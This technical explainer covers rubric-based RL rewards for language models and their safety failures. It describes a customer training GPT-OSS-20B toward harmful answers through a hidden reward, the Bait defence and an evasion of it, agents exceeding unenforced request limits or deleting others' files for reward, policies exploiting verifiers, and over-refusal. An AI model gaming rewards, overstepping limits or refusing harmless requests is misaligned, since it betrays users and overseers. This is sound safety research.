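Omissions are harder to detect than harmful content. A rubric for a question about taking two medicines together might cover tone, length and structure but leave out the dangerous interaction between the medicines. The rubric contains nothing harmful for a filter to flag, yet an answer without the warning can earn full marks. To detect the omission, the filter would have to determine what a good answer needs, which is most of the work of writing a rubric.

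### Repairing rubrics before training

One way to find such gaps is to look for answers that exploit the rubric before the policy finds them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses cooperating models to do this for gaps in quality. It starts with a rubric that a language model wrote from the prompt alone. An attacking model then writes an answer intended to meet every criterion despite a serious defect. If the verifier gives this answer full marks, another model checks that the defect is real and that it makes the answer substantially worse.

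A repair model then revises the rubric to catch the defect. The revision is accepted only if the same answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

In one example, the prompt is about the capital of France and the original rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks that claim.

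Yang and colleagues tested the repaired rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is better than the other. The repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1 percent of the time, averaged over the nine sets and with half credit for ties, compared with 70.1 percent for the original rubrics and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7 percent when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out an actual flawed answer, perhaps because some of the imagined defects led to criteria that penalized good answers.

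Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies with GRPO on 2,000 real user requests, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The benchmarks all measure answer quality, so they don't show whether the policies became safer.

One of the nine sets of answer pairs concerns safety. Repair raised accuracy only slightly on this set, from 89.9 to 91.6 percent, and some other methods meant to produce better rubrics lowered it: one that refines criteria step by step scored 80.9 percent, and three models trained to write rubrics scored between 65.8 and 74.8 percent. Yu and colleagues saw a similar drop in safety when reinforcement learning improved their model's rubrics in every other category. Developers who change how a model generates rubrics should therefore test the new rubrics on safety separately, since an improvement in average quality can hide a decline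 in safety.

This kind of repair does not prevent malicious use. The model that confirms defects checks whether an answer properly completes the task, and a frightening letter does complete the landlord's task. The method would probably make a harmful rubric more demanding, because each round would stop another kind of half-hearted harmful answer from scoring well.

The same loop could perhaps search for answers that earn full marks but endanger someone. The attacking model would have to write these answers, and the confirming model would have to judge their danger instead of their quality. Yang and colleagues did not try this. They acknowledge that the confirming model's mistakes can end up in the revised rubric and that building each rubric takes many model calls, and a search for harm would have both problems.

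### Criteria and weights that change during training

A filter that runs once, before training, checks only the first version of each rubric. Kim and colleagues report that the tutor in LLM-as-a-Tutor, the method that makes easy prompts harder, added an average of 0.83 constraints per prompt over three passes. That is about 3,300 constraints across their 3,994 prompts, each with its own criteria. The published procedure uses these constraints in training as soon as the tutor writes them. The quality ratings described earlier came from samples of a few hundred constraints and were meant to evaluate the method, not to decide which constraints to admit.

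Additions that each look harmless can also add up to something harmful. Suppose a prompt asks how a common type of door lock works. The first pass adds a requirement that the answer name a popular model, the second that it describe the model's known weaknesses, and the third that it give ordered steps someone could follow in under two minutes without a key. A filter that checks only the latest constraint might flag none of these. After each pass, the filter should reread the whole current prompt and the whole rubric.

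Rescreening takes little compute. The tutor changed about 28 percent of the prompts (roughly 1,100) on each pass. Each prompt already requires 40 to 80 verifier calls per pass, because the verifier grades eight rollouts on five to ten criteria. One screening call for every changed prompt would increase the total number of calls by less than 1 percent.

The filter should also run when only the rubric has changed. Kim and colleagues compared their method with one in which the tutor keeps the prompt unchanged and adds criteria that target weaknesses in the policy's answers. A filter that reran only when the prompt changed would miss all the added criteria.

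Weights can also change, as in *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which gives less weight to criteria the policy already meets so that training concentrates on those it still fails. Apart from a small smoothing constant, it multiplies each original weight by $(1-P)^2$ and rescales the results to the original total. Here $P$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the rollouts meet the criterion, with high-scoring rollouts counting for more.

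Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria, one of which asks for a safety warning. If $P$ is 0.95 for the warning and 0.5 for the other three, the warning's share of the total weight falls from 25 percent to about 0.3 percent. Its share rises again if the policy stops giving the warning, because the method recalculates $P$ for every group of rollouts. But a reviewer who approved the rubric because a quarter of the reward depended on the warning would have approved a very different weighting from the one used in training.

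### Reward functions that the customer keeps

A training company can't always read the rubric. On Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service, the customer's program chooses the prompts and calculates the rewards, while the company generates the rollouts and updates the policy. The company sends each group of rollouts to the customer's program and receives a list of numbers, so the customer can use a rubric without the company seeing it.

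Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, tested whether a customer could misuse this arrangement. Through Tinker, they trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on harmful prompts with a reward that favoured harmful answers. A separate model rated how harmful GPT-OSS-20B's answers were on three benchmarks, and the average rating rose from about 1.9 before training to 66.6 afterwards. (The paper gives a baseline average of 0.21, which leaves out the benchmark with the highest baseline.) The rating rose most on the two benchmarks that had not supplied the training prompts. Huang and colleagues estimated that such an attack could cost as little as 20 dollars. They deleted the trained model after the experiment.

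Their defence, Bait, tests the hidden reward function by showing it answers that the company knows to be harmful. The company first trains a separate *bait model* that gives harmful answers to harmful prompts. During the customer's training, it replaces some of the policy's rollouts with answers from the bait model and sends the mixed group to the customer's program without saying which is which. When the rewards come back, it calculates

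$$\delta = \text{mean reward of the bait answers} - \text{mean reward of the policy's answers}$$

If $\delta$ is negative, training continues normally. If $\delta$ is zero or positive, the company reverses the sign of every reward in the group. In either case, the update uses only the policy's own answers.

Suppose the customer's program scores four of the policy's answers to a harmful prompt, along with two bait answers. The policy's three refusals get 0 and its one compliant answer gets 8, for a mean of 2. The bait answers get 8 and 9, for a mean of 8.5. Since $\delta$ is 6.5, the company reverses the policy's rewards to 0, 0, 0 and −8. GRPO then gives the compliant answer an advantage of −1.73 instead of +1.73, and each refusal +0.58 instead of −0.58, which trains the policy to refuse.

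With Bait, the company decides separately for each group whether to reverse the rewards, so it doesn't need to classify the reward function as a whole. This suits a compliance reward, which is harmful on some prompts and useful on others. If the policy mostly refuses a harmful prompt, the bait answers would score higher than the policy's own, and the company would reverse the rewards. Training would proceed on a harmless task that the policy does well, because its answers should score higher than the bait. The method could therefore catch careless customers as well as malicious ones.

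Huang and colleagues could not change how Tinker generates rollouts, so they tested the defence on their own system. One prompt in five was harmful, and the rest came from one of three harmless tasks. Each group had 24 answers, six of them from the bait model. The table gives averages over three runs. A higher harm score means more harmful answers, and task accuracy is in percent.

| Harmless task | Harm score without Bait | Harm score with Bait | Task accuracy without Bait | Task accuracy with Bait |
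|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with playing cards | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9 | 95.7 |
| Simulated household chores | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Simulated online shopping | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0 | 61.1 |

Bait greatly reduced harm in all three settings and left task accuracy almost unchanged. Harm scores varied more between runs in the last two settings (±11.5 for the chores and ±14.0 for the shopping). Those runs used a smaller model and lasted at least three times as long as those in the first setting, so the tasks themselves may not explain the variation.

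The runs without Bait also show that a large majority of harmless prompts doesn't cancel out the effect of a harmful minority. Four fifths of the prompts were harmless, and the models still became much more harmful. With no defence, harm also rose as the share of harmful prompts increased. However, a fifth is far more than the 0.1 percent left after the prompt filter above, so these runs don't show how dangerous that remainder is.

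Throughout training, Bait missed fewer than 10 percent of the groups scored by a harmful reward function. Early on, it also wrongly flagged as many as 75 percent of the groups scored by a harmless one, because the policy could not yet do the task and nearly every answer got 0, including the bait answers. This made $\delta$ zero, which counts as a detection. The share of false alarms fell as the policy improved.

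These errors did little damage because reversing a set of all-zero rewards changes nothing. That explanation depends on the harmless tasks using all-or-nothing rewards for correctness.

Rubric rewards usually give partial credit, so exact ties are rare. A false alarm would therefore usually reverse real differences in reward and train the policy to do the harmless task worse. False alarms could be common, because early in training the bait model might be about as good at the task as the policy, and its answers would then score higher in roughly half the groups. Huang and colleagues did not test a rubric, so a provider would need to check for this problem before using Bait on rubric-graded training. It might reduce the problem by applying Bait only to prompts that a guard model had flagged, which would also keep those prompts in training.

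Huang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the probability of missing a harmful reward function:

$$p_{\text{miss}} \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\min(\varepsilon,\,G-\varepsilon)\,\beta^2}{2C^2}\right)$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $\varepsilon$ the number of bait answers, $\beta$ the average value of $\delta$ under a harmful reward and $C$ the highest possible reward. In the paper's data, bait answers mostly scored between 6 and 10 and the policy's answers between 0 and 2, so $\beta$ is around 7 if $C$ is 10. With six bait answers out of 24, the limit is then about 46 percent. The measured rate was far lower, so the evidence for Bait comes from the experiments, not from this guarantee. Using twelve bait answers would lower the limit to about 11 percent, but in the experiments it gave no better protection. Even one bait answer per group kept the harm score at 6.1.

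The defence also worked when the attacker's harmful prompts came from datasets other than the one used to train the bait model, with harm scores of 6.6 and 6.8 on two such datasets. On three newer models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Bait lowered the average harm score from 20.7 to 8.3. The smallest model improved the most, because the larger ones were less affected by the attack without the defence. Running the bait model increased training time by 3.8 percent and graphics memory use by 47 percent.

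A customer who knew about Bait and adjusted the rewards to evade it got past detection in up to about 30 percent of groups but did not make the policy much more harmful. Huang and colleagues tested only one such strategy, which they designed themselves. They also used the same model to supply the attacker's reward and to measure harm. The undefended policies were trained on that model's scores, so their harm scores may be somewhat too high.

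Bait also seems likely to miss some harmful rewards. It compares bait answers with the policy's answers, so it works best when the policy refuses. The policy would probably comply with the landlord's innocent-looking prompt straight away. A generic harmful letter from the bait model could fail the rubric's specific requirements and score lower than the policy's answer, and the company would then leave the harmful reward in place. A guard model misses the same kind of prompt, so combining the two defences would help less than their separate error rates suggest.

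### What training providers check

OpenAI can read more of the reward than Tinker's operator can, because customers of its reinforcement fine-tuning service submit a *grader* along with their prompts, and OpenAI's platform runs it. The grader can be a simple program, a language model with written instructions or a combination. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, the training set must pass an automated screening "for product safety reasons" when a job starts, and the test set is also screened.

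The guide's instructions for defining a grader don't mention such a check. Some grading material would still be screened, because each line of the training file can include extra fields for the grader, such as a reference answer. A customer could put a separate rubric for each prompt in those fields. Instructions that apply to every prompt would normally go in the grader instead. OpenAI may well screen graders too, but a customer or an outside researcher can't tell from these instructions.

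The question matters less for OpenAI now that it has closed the platform to new users and is winding it down. Microsoft offers the same kind of training for OpenAI's o4-mini and, in a private preview, for GPT-5, according to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' content, by automated or manual review, so it may screen content before training but doesn't promise to. Customers are responsible for their own datasets, and the company can suspend them immediately for breaking its acceptable-use policy. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also covers its own models, including when customers use them through Tinker. Any checks running when Huang and colleagues carried out their attack did not stop it.

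Suspension also comes too late for some models. The service terms let customers download certain open models after modifying them on Tinker. Once a customer has the weights, the company can no longer monitor the model's behavior or switch it off, so its best opportunities to prevent misuse are before and during training.

Strict screening also has drawbacks for providers and researchers. *Bait* required training a model to be harmful, as would most studies of how safety training fails. An Alignment Forum post, *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, notes that OpenAI's default moderation could interfere with some safety research, though the company might agree to lift it. A provider that wants to allow such work needs a way to tell researchers from attackers, but the two may submit data that looks the same.

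### What the policy loses when harmful prompts go

A perfect filter would still leave the policy with no training in how to refuse harmful prompts at this stage. The policy starts with whatever refusal behavior it learned in earlier safety training, and thousands of updates then reward it for following instructions. If those updates make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, nothing in the filtered data corrects the change.

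The Stanford HAI brief reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can also compromise safety, including data meant to make a model more responsive to its users. Models answered significantly more harmful requests after training on several popular datasets of this kind. The finding comes from 2023 models trained by imitation, and on-policy reinforcement learning may weaken refusals less. Even so, a developer can't conclude from clean training prompts that a model is safe.

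The 4,950 harmless prompts wrongly flagged in the earlier example would mostly be ones that resemble harmful prompts, such as questions about overdoses, household poisons, historical massacres or computer security, rather than a random sample of the collection. If 10,000 of the harmless prompts dealt with subjects like these and most of the false alarms fell among them, the policy would lose nearly half its practice in answering them helpfully. These are the subjects on which it most needs to learn to distinguish harmless questions from harmful ones.

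A developer can avoid some of this loss by sending flagged prompts to a second review and putting the harmless ones back. Bait shows that the harmful ones can also be kept, since reversing the rewards turns an attacker's prompts into practice at refusing. In the runs with card arithmetic, the policy's harm score was 6.75 before training and 6.8 afterwards, so this practice maintained its refusals without improving them.

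A more direct option for a developer who controls the rubric is to keep the harmful prompts and write criteria that reward a good refusal. This also needs care. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that when human annotators lack precise instructions, their safety data can make a model overly cautious or judgmental. They add that changing the model's behaviour later may mean paying to collect or relabel data.

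## Putting safety criteria into the reward

If no criterion in the rubric concerns harm, the policy gets no reward for avoiding it. The penalty for drifting from the reference model slows change, but it doesn't protect safe behaviour more than any other existing behaviour. If a harmful way of doing a task also completes more of the task, it gets a higher reward.

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks with this last property and used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on them. In one type of task, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) completes computing jobs using local computation and requests to an external service. The instructions limit how many requests it may make, but the software doesn't enforce the limit. The agent can reach its minimum goal within the limit, but it gets more done by exceeding it.

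Shen trained one policy on a reward for work done and another on the same reward, minus 1 if the run's log showed a violation. The table compares both policies with the untrained model. The maximum work score is 1.

| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion, restricted permission | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done, restricted permission | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
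| Work done, wider permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The safe-completion figures represent 35, 12 and 44 of 48 attempts, with two attempts on each of 24 tasks. All three models reached the minimum goal every time, so violations alone caused the fall to 25 percent. A developer who measured only the work would have seen a clear improvement. The penalty didn't make the policy avoid the external service. When wider permission allowed it, the policy used more requests than the restricted limit in 93.8 percent of attempts, up from 68.8 percent before training.

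Mixing in tasks without this conflict delayed the damage but didn't prevent it. In a run where only a quarter of the tasks rewarded violations, 97.9 percent of restricted attempts included a profitable violation after 128 updates. Adding the penalty late helped less. A policy that had learned to exceed the limit still did so in 34 of 48 attempts after further training with the penalty, compared with 44 without it.

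This is good evidence that omitting safety from the reward can make a model less safe, though it comes from one small model and one trained policy per condition. The evidence that adding safety criteria to the reward fixes the problem is narrower, because software detected violations from a complete log, whereas a rubric's verifier often has to judge harm from text and can get it wrong.

### What each kind of reward lets the policy trade away

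Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a shared server. The rubric has three task criteria: the agent frees the requested space (weight 5), lists what it removed (3) and finishes within ten minutes (2). A fourth criterion, with weight −2, describes deleting other people's files without permission.

A careful run checks who owns each file and takes too long. It earns 5 and 3 points for the task and 2 for safety, which is 10/12 under the formula given earlier. A reckless run deletes a colleague's files and finishes on time. It earns 5, 3 and 2 points for the task and none for safety, which is also 10/12. Both runs get the same advantage, so the update can't favour the careful one.

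In a weighted sum, enough task credit can outweigh a safety violation. Here, deleting the files raises the policy's reward whenever it gains more than 2 points of task credit. If the safety weight is $v$ and a safe run earns $t$ of the 10 task points, the safe run scores higher than a reckless run that earns all 10 only if $t + v > 10$. For every safe run to score higher, even one that does none of the task, $v$ must exceed the total weight of the task criteria.

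Rubric instructions can make safety criteria seem to count for more than they do. Gunjal and colleagues tell the model that writes their rubrics to label safety checks "Essential", because omitting one invalidates the response. But with the fixed weights given earlier, omitting a safety check (weight 1.0) lowers the reward no more than missing one important criterion (0.7) and one optional one (0.3).

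*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces a decline in answer quality to the same cause. Each criterion earns a fixed share of the reward however hard it is, so a policy can gain reward by meeting easy criteria instead of the one that matters. The paper's remedy is to group the criteria and give reward for a group only when all of its criteria are met. The protection this gives depends on how the criteria are grouped. If the file-deletion criterion shares a group with freeing the space, the reckless run drops to 5/12 and the careful run keeps its 10/12. If it shares a group with the time limit, both runs lose the reward for that group and tie again at 8/12.

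A developer can instead calculate the task score first and subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for any violation, as Shen did. The best permitted run then beats the best violating run exactly when

$$\lambda > V_{\text{violating}} - V_{\text{permitted}}$$

where the two values are the highest task rewards available with and without a violation. The developer rarely knows this gap outside constructed tasks, which makes a very large penalty tempting.

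Under GRPO, very large safety penalties weaken the training signal for task performance. Suppose three safe runs have task scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and a fourth run does the whole task but commits a violation. With a penalty of 1, the advantages are +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. With a penalty of 10, they are +0.62, +0.58, +0.53 and −1.73. The larger penalty inflates the standard deviation, which GRPO divides by, so the gap between the best and worst safe runs shrinks from 1.07 to 0.09. The policy then learns to avoid the violation but almost nothing about doing the task well.

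A gate avoids this problem by setting the reward to zero after a violation, which keeps scores between 0 and 1. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) uses a gate in a simulated emergency department. A run that fails any safety-critical criterion scores zero; otherwise, its reward is the share of all criteria it meets. The models tested routinely met 10 of 11 criteria but scored zero because the one they failed was safety-critical.

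*CARE* (2026) writes the same rule as a multiplication, though its gate targets reward hacking:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times \prod_{k \in \text{gate}} g_k$$

As before, $g_k$ is 0 for an unmet criterion, so failing one gate criterion cancels the reward from all the others. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a softer version that tolerates one partly met essential criterion but gives zero if two are partly met or if one fails outright.

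The table applies these rules to the server example. The penalty column uses the share of task points earned, minus 1 for the deletion.

| Run | Sum, safety weight 2 | Sum, safety weight 11 | Penalty of 1 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, whole task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Safe, too slow | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Unsafe, whole task | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

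A gate sets the reward to zero for any safety violation, so task credit cannot offset one. But trivial and catastrophic violations then get the same reward, and if every rollout in a group fails the gate, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. On *HealthCraft*'s longest workflows, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 often met around half of the criteria but almost always failed at least one safety-critical criterion, so most groups on such tasks would contain only zeros.

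Dent did not train a model with this reward and warns against using it for training as it stands. Many of the safety criteria prohibit something, so a policy could meet most of these by doing very little. In a pilot of 60 runs, criteria of this kind passed 92.9 percent of the time.

A constraint sets a permitted rate of violations instead of a price:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{violation}) \le d$$

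Typically the algorithm raises the penalty while violations exceed the limit $d$ and lowers it when they fall below $d$, so the developer no longer has to guess the right penalty. But with a limit of 1 percent, the policy can still commit the violations that increase the reward most, and these may be the most harmful.

### From rule-based rewards to RUBAS

In 2024, OpenAI published two ways of rewarding safety. Mu and colleagues developed rule-based rewards, in which a language model checks simple facts about an answer, such as whether a refusal apologizes briefly or judges the user. Their method combines the results into a safety score and adds it to a reward for helpfulness. Deliberative alignment, by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, teaches a model the text of OpenAI's safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. During reinforcement learning, a judge model with access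 to the policies supplies the reward.

Both methods were built mainly for chat. An agent can also do harm through the tools it uses, even if its final message is harmless. Sha and colleagues (2025) proposed a simple rule-based reward for agents. On a harmful prompt, for example, the agent has to refuse and call no tools. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces such rules with a rubric covering the whole run.

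Their rubric has four dimensions: whether the agent uses tools safely, whether it passes safe inputs to them, whether its response is safe and whether it is helpful. GPT-5.1 writes yes-or-no criteria for each task. Ordinary software checks all of them except whether the agent refused, which a guard model decides. Each dimension gets a score from −1 to 1, and the reward is their weighted average. The weights depend on the type of prompt:

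| Dimension | Benign prompts | Sensitive prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Tool inputs | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Response | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Helpfulness | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

These weights determine whether the 10/12 problem returns. Suppose one run violates every tool-use criterion but is otherwise perfect, while another is fully safe but meets only half of the helpfulness criteria. The safe run wins by 0.71 to 0.41 on a sensitive prompt, but loses by 0.33 to 0.78 on a benign one. Violating a strict criterion triggers a penalty score only for that dimension, so training could still favour the reckless run if someone labels the server request benign.

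Loye and colleagues trained three models on 2,353 synthetic tasks, 85 percent of them harmful. They used GRPO to compare their reward with the rule-based reward and a guard model's overall verdict. They also tried direct preference optimization on answers ranked by their rubric, and imitation of safe runs. Risk in the table is the average failure rate or harm score, in percent, on four benchmarks of agent safety. Tool accuracy measures correct function calls on ordinary tasks, also in percent.

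| Training | Qwen3-8B: risk | Tool accuracy | Qwen3-14B: risk | Tool accuracy | GLM-4.7-Flash: risk | Tool accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 85.3 | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| Rule-based reward | 24.2 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 81.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Guard model | 26.0 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 82.3 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| Preference optimization | 37.6 | 60.7 | 11.8 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Imitation | 39.1 | 57.6 | 38.1 | 57.0 | 36.8 | 65.0 |
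| RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 | 24.8 | 82.5 | 28.2 | 71.0 |

Broken models that repeated text or failed to call tools had the lowest risk scores, so a low score means little without a measure of usefulness. Among the working models, RUBAS had the lowest risk in all three comparisons. Its lead over the rule-based reward was large on Qwen3-8B but only 1.6 points on Qwen3-14B, which still followed malicious instructions in 78 percent of direct prompt-injection tests.

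When Loye and colleagues removed one dimension at a time, dropping response safety raised risk the most, by 12 points. Dropping the criteria on tool inputs lowered risk by 6.2 points but cut tool accuracy by 3.8. Adding safety criteria therefore doesn't always improve measured safety, though the tool-input criteria seem to help the agent use its tools correctly.

In one test, a user asked the agent to clear unnecessary files. Most of the comparison models deleted files, while the RUBAS model asked for confirmation first. Asking is sensible when a deletion might be irreversible, but it would be a nuisance on routine jobs. The tool-accuracy test covers ordinary function calls, so it wouldn't show whether the model had become too cautious with harmless requests that sound risky.

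### When all the rollouts behave alike

GRPO learns about safety only from groups that contain both safe and unsafe rollouts. If the policy answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the chance of a mixed group of $G$ rollouts as

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts, 99 percent of groups are mixed when $p$ is 0.5, 57 percent when it is 0.9, and only 8 percent, as found earlier, when it is 0.99. The formula is symmetric, so a policy that is almost always unsafe on a prompt learns as little about safety from that prompt as one that is almost always safe.

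When the reward also includes task criteria, a group whose rollouts are all safe still produces an update. Every rollout gets the same safety credit, which raises each score and the group's mean equally and so cancels out of the advantage. The update therefore depends only on the task criteria, as it would under a compliance reward. The safety criterion opposes a drift towards harm only once some rollouts have become unsafe.

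Chen and colleagues are more concerned about the opposite case, in which every answer in a group is unsafe. When they trained models on harmful prompts with a reward of 1 for safe answers and 0 for unsafe ones, about half of the groups contained only unsafe answers and so gave no direction for improvement. Many GRPO set-ups also include an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. With no safety signal to oppose it, this bonus spreads probability over more kinds of unsafe answer. In theory, at the paper's settings, an unsafe answer nine times as likely as another would become only three times as likely. Unsafe answers did become more varied during training. The GRPO objective that Kim and colleagues use has no entropy bonus, so this second problem depends on the set-up.

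Chen and colleagues supply the missing direction by adding a supervised term that trains the policy to imitate a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt. This term works even when all eight rollouts are unsafe, but someone has to provide the reference answers. Their full method, Beacon, also discards the least informative rollouts and includes two measures against *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests.

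### How over-refusal arises

A refusal almost always passes a safety check. If a reward measures only safety, refusing a harmless question about medicines scores at least as well as answering it, and occasional verifier errors are enough to make refusing score higher on average.

Large penalties create the same incentive even when the reward includes the task. Suppose a complete answer scores 1, a refusal scores 0 and a violation subtracts 10. If the verifier wrongly flags more than one in ten good answers on a sensitive subject, refusing scores better on average. Under the gate in the server example, refusing would score better only if the verifier wrongly flagged more than five in six, because a refusal scores only 2/12.

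Beacon scores harmful prompts on safety alone. On benign prompts, it uses the lower of the safety score and the mean of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores. A needless refusal that scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty would get 0.6, instead of the 1.0 it would get on safety alone. An answer that scores 0.9 on all three would get 0.9. Beacon also penalizes drift from the original model on benign prompts.

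The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over three benchmarks, and the percentage of harmless prompts refused in XSTest, a benchmark of exaggerated caution. The paper's own average combines the two, which hides any trade-off between them.

| Model | Harmful: before | Plain GRPO | Beacon | Over-refusal: before | Plain GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 | 33.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
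| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 20.0 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9 | 30.8 | 21.5 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0 | 13.0 | 8.2 | 0.4 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

Plain GRPO reduced harmful answers most on the last model, but it also made that model refuse a quarter of harmless prompts. On Qwen3-4B, it slightly increased harmful answers. Beacon did better overall on both harmful answers and refusals of harmless prompts, but the reference answers probably explain much of its advantage in safety. ThinkSafe, a supervised method that supplied those answers, already cut the paper's combined error on Qwen3-8B to 4.5 percent, compared with 15.5 percent for plain GRPO and 1.9 percent for Beacon.

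The measures against over-refusal had a clearer effect. Without either, Beacon's version of Qwen3-8B refused 14.4 percent of the harmless prompts. The new reward for benign prompts alone reduced this to 6.6 percent, the drift penalty alone to 7.8 percent, and both together to 1.2 percent.

Both measures require the developer to know which prompts are harmful. If the developer took the labels from the prompt filter in the earlier example, 4,950 of the 5,850 prompts marked harmful would be harmless. Beacon would score responses to those prompts on safety alone, and the policy would learn that refusing them earns full marks.

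## What optimisation does to a rewarded criterion

Suppose 30 of a policy's 100 answers to medical questions advise the user to see a doctor, and 24 of those 30 are safe. Of the other 70 answers, 35 are safe. The advice is a useful sign of safety, because 80 percent of the answers that contain it are safe, compared with 50 percent of the rest. A developer then adds "advises the user to see a doctor" to the reward, and the policy learns to end every answer with this advice but changes nothing else. The score on this criterion rises from 30 to 100 percent. The number of safe answers is still 59, and the advice no longer helps distinguish them from the unsafe ones.

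The criterion was a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the quality the developer wanted. The penalties and gates described earlier also depend on proxies, because they can respond only to the verifier's verdicts.

Training can raise scores without improving answers, for two reasons. The verifier may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, for example because the answer mentions doctors in passing. Or the answer may meet every criterion and still be worse than before, because the rubric leaves out something important. A more accurate verifier reduces the first problem but can't fill gaps in the rubric. Both problems can arise without any intent on the policy's part. GRPO reinforces high-scoring rollouts even when the score results from a mistake.

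### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues measured both problems. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical prompts and separately on science prompts. Each subject had two runs that differed only in the verifier, with a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) in the first and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in the second. After every 25 training steps, three frontier models that played no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) used the same rubrics to grade the trained model's answers to 300 test prompts per subject.

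A rising training score can reflect better answers, exploited errors or both. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at *newly credited* criteria, which the verifier accepts at one checkpoint after rejecting them at the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of this new credit that all three outside judges reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \,\in\, A_t \cap B_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \,\in\, A_t} w_c}$$

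$A_t$ is the set of criteria, across all test prompts, that the verifier newly credits at checkpoint $t$. $B_t$ is the subset of $A_t$ that all three judges reject, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. Suppose the verifier newly credits four criteria with weights 4, 2, 2 and 2, and all three judges reject only the first. The exploitation rate is then 40 percent. If even one judge accepted that criterion, the rate would be zero, so the measure probably understates the problem.

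With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Larger versions of the policy, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better when trained on the medical prompts with the weak verifier. Their rates also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

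The rate could rise without any new exploitation, because as real improvements run out, borderline criteria that flip between checkpoints make up more of the new credit. But the answers also got worse. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the outside judges' score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's own score kept rising. On HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria and had a different grader, the score also rose, from 0.214 to 0.293, and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper says 25 percent). With the strong verifier, the policy ended at 0.316, close to its peak of 0.319.

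The 15 to 28 percent that remains under the strong verifier is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all these models with human experts on a separate set of answers, using an F1 score averaged over passes and failures. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, the same as each outside judge and as the three judges' unanimous verdicts, so the judges may sometimes be wrong when they overrule the strong verifier. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

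To find out how the verifiers went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and a smaller model sort the explanations. They found three types of error, shown here with invented safety examples:

| Verifier's error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for an overdose warning and the dose at which the danger starts. The answer gives only the warning. |
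| Treats something implied as if the answer stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks the agent to confirm that it has the owner's permission. The agent writes that the files looked unused. |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a particular interaction between two medicines. The answer says that mixing medicines can be risky. |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. A better verifier may therefore have the same weak points but err less often. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should remove many errors of the first type, but it also creates more items for which a policy can earn credit separately, which causes another problem when the reward is a weighted sum.

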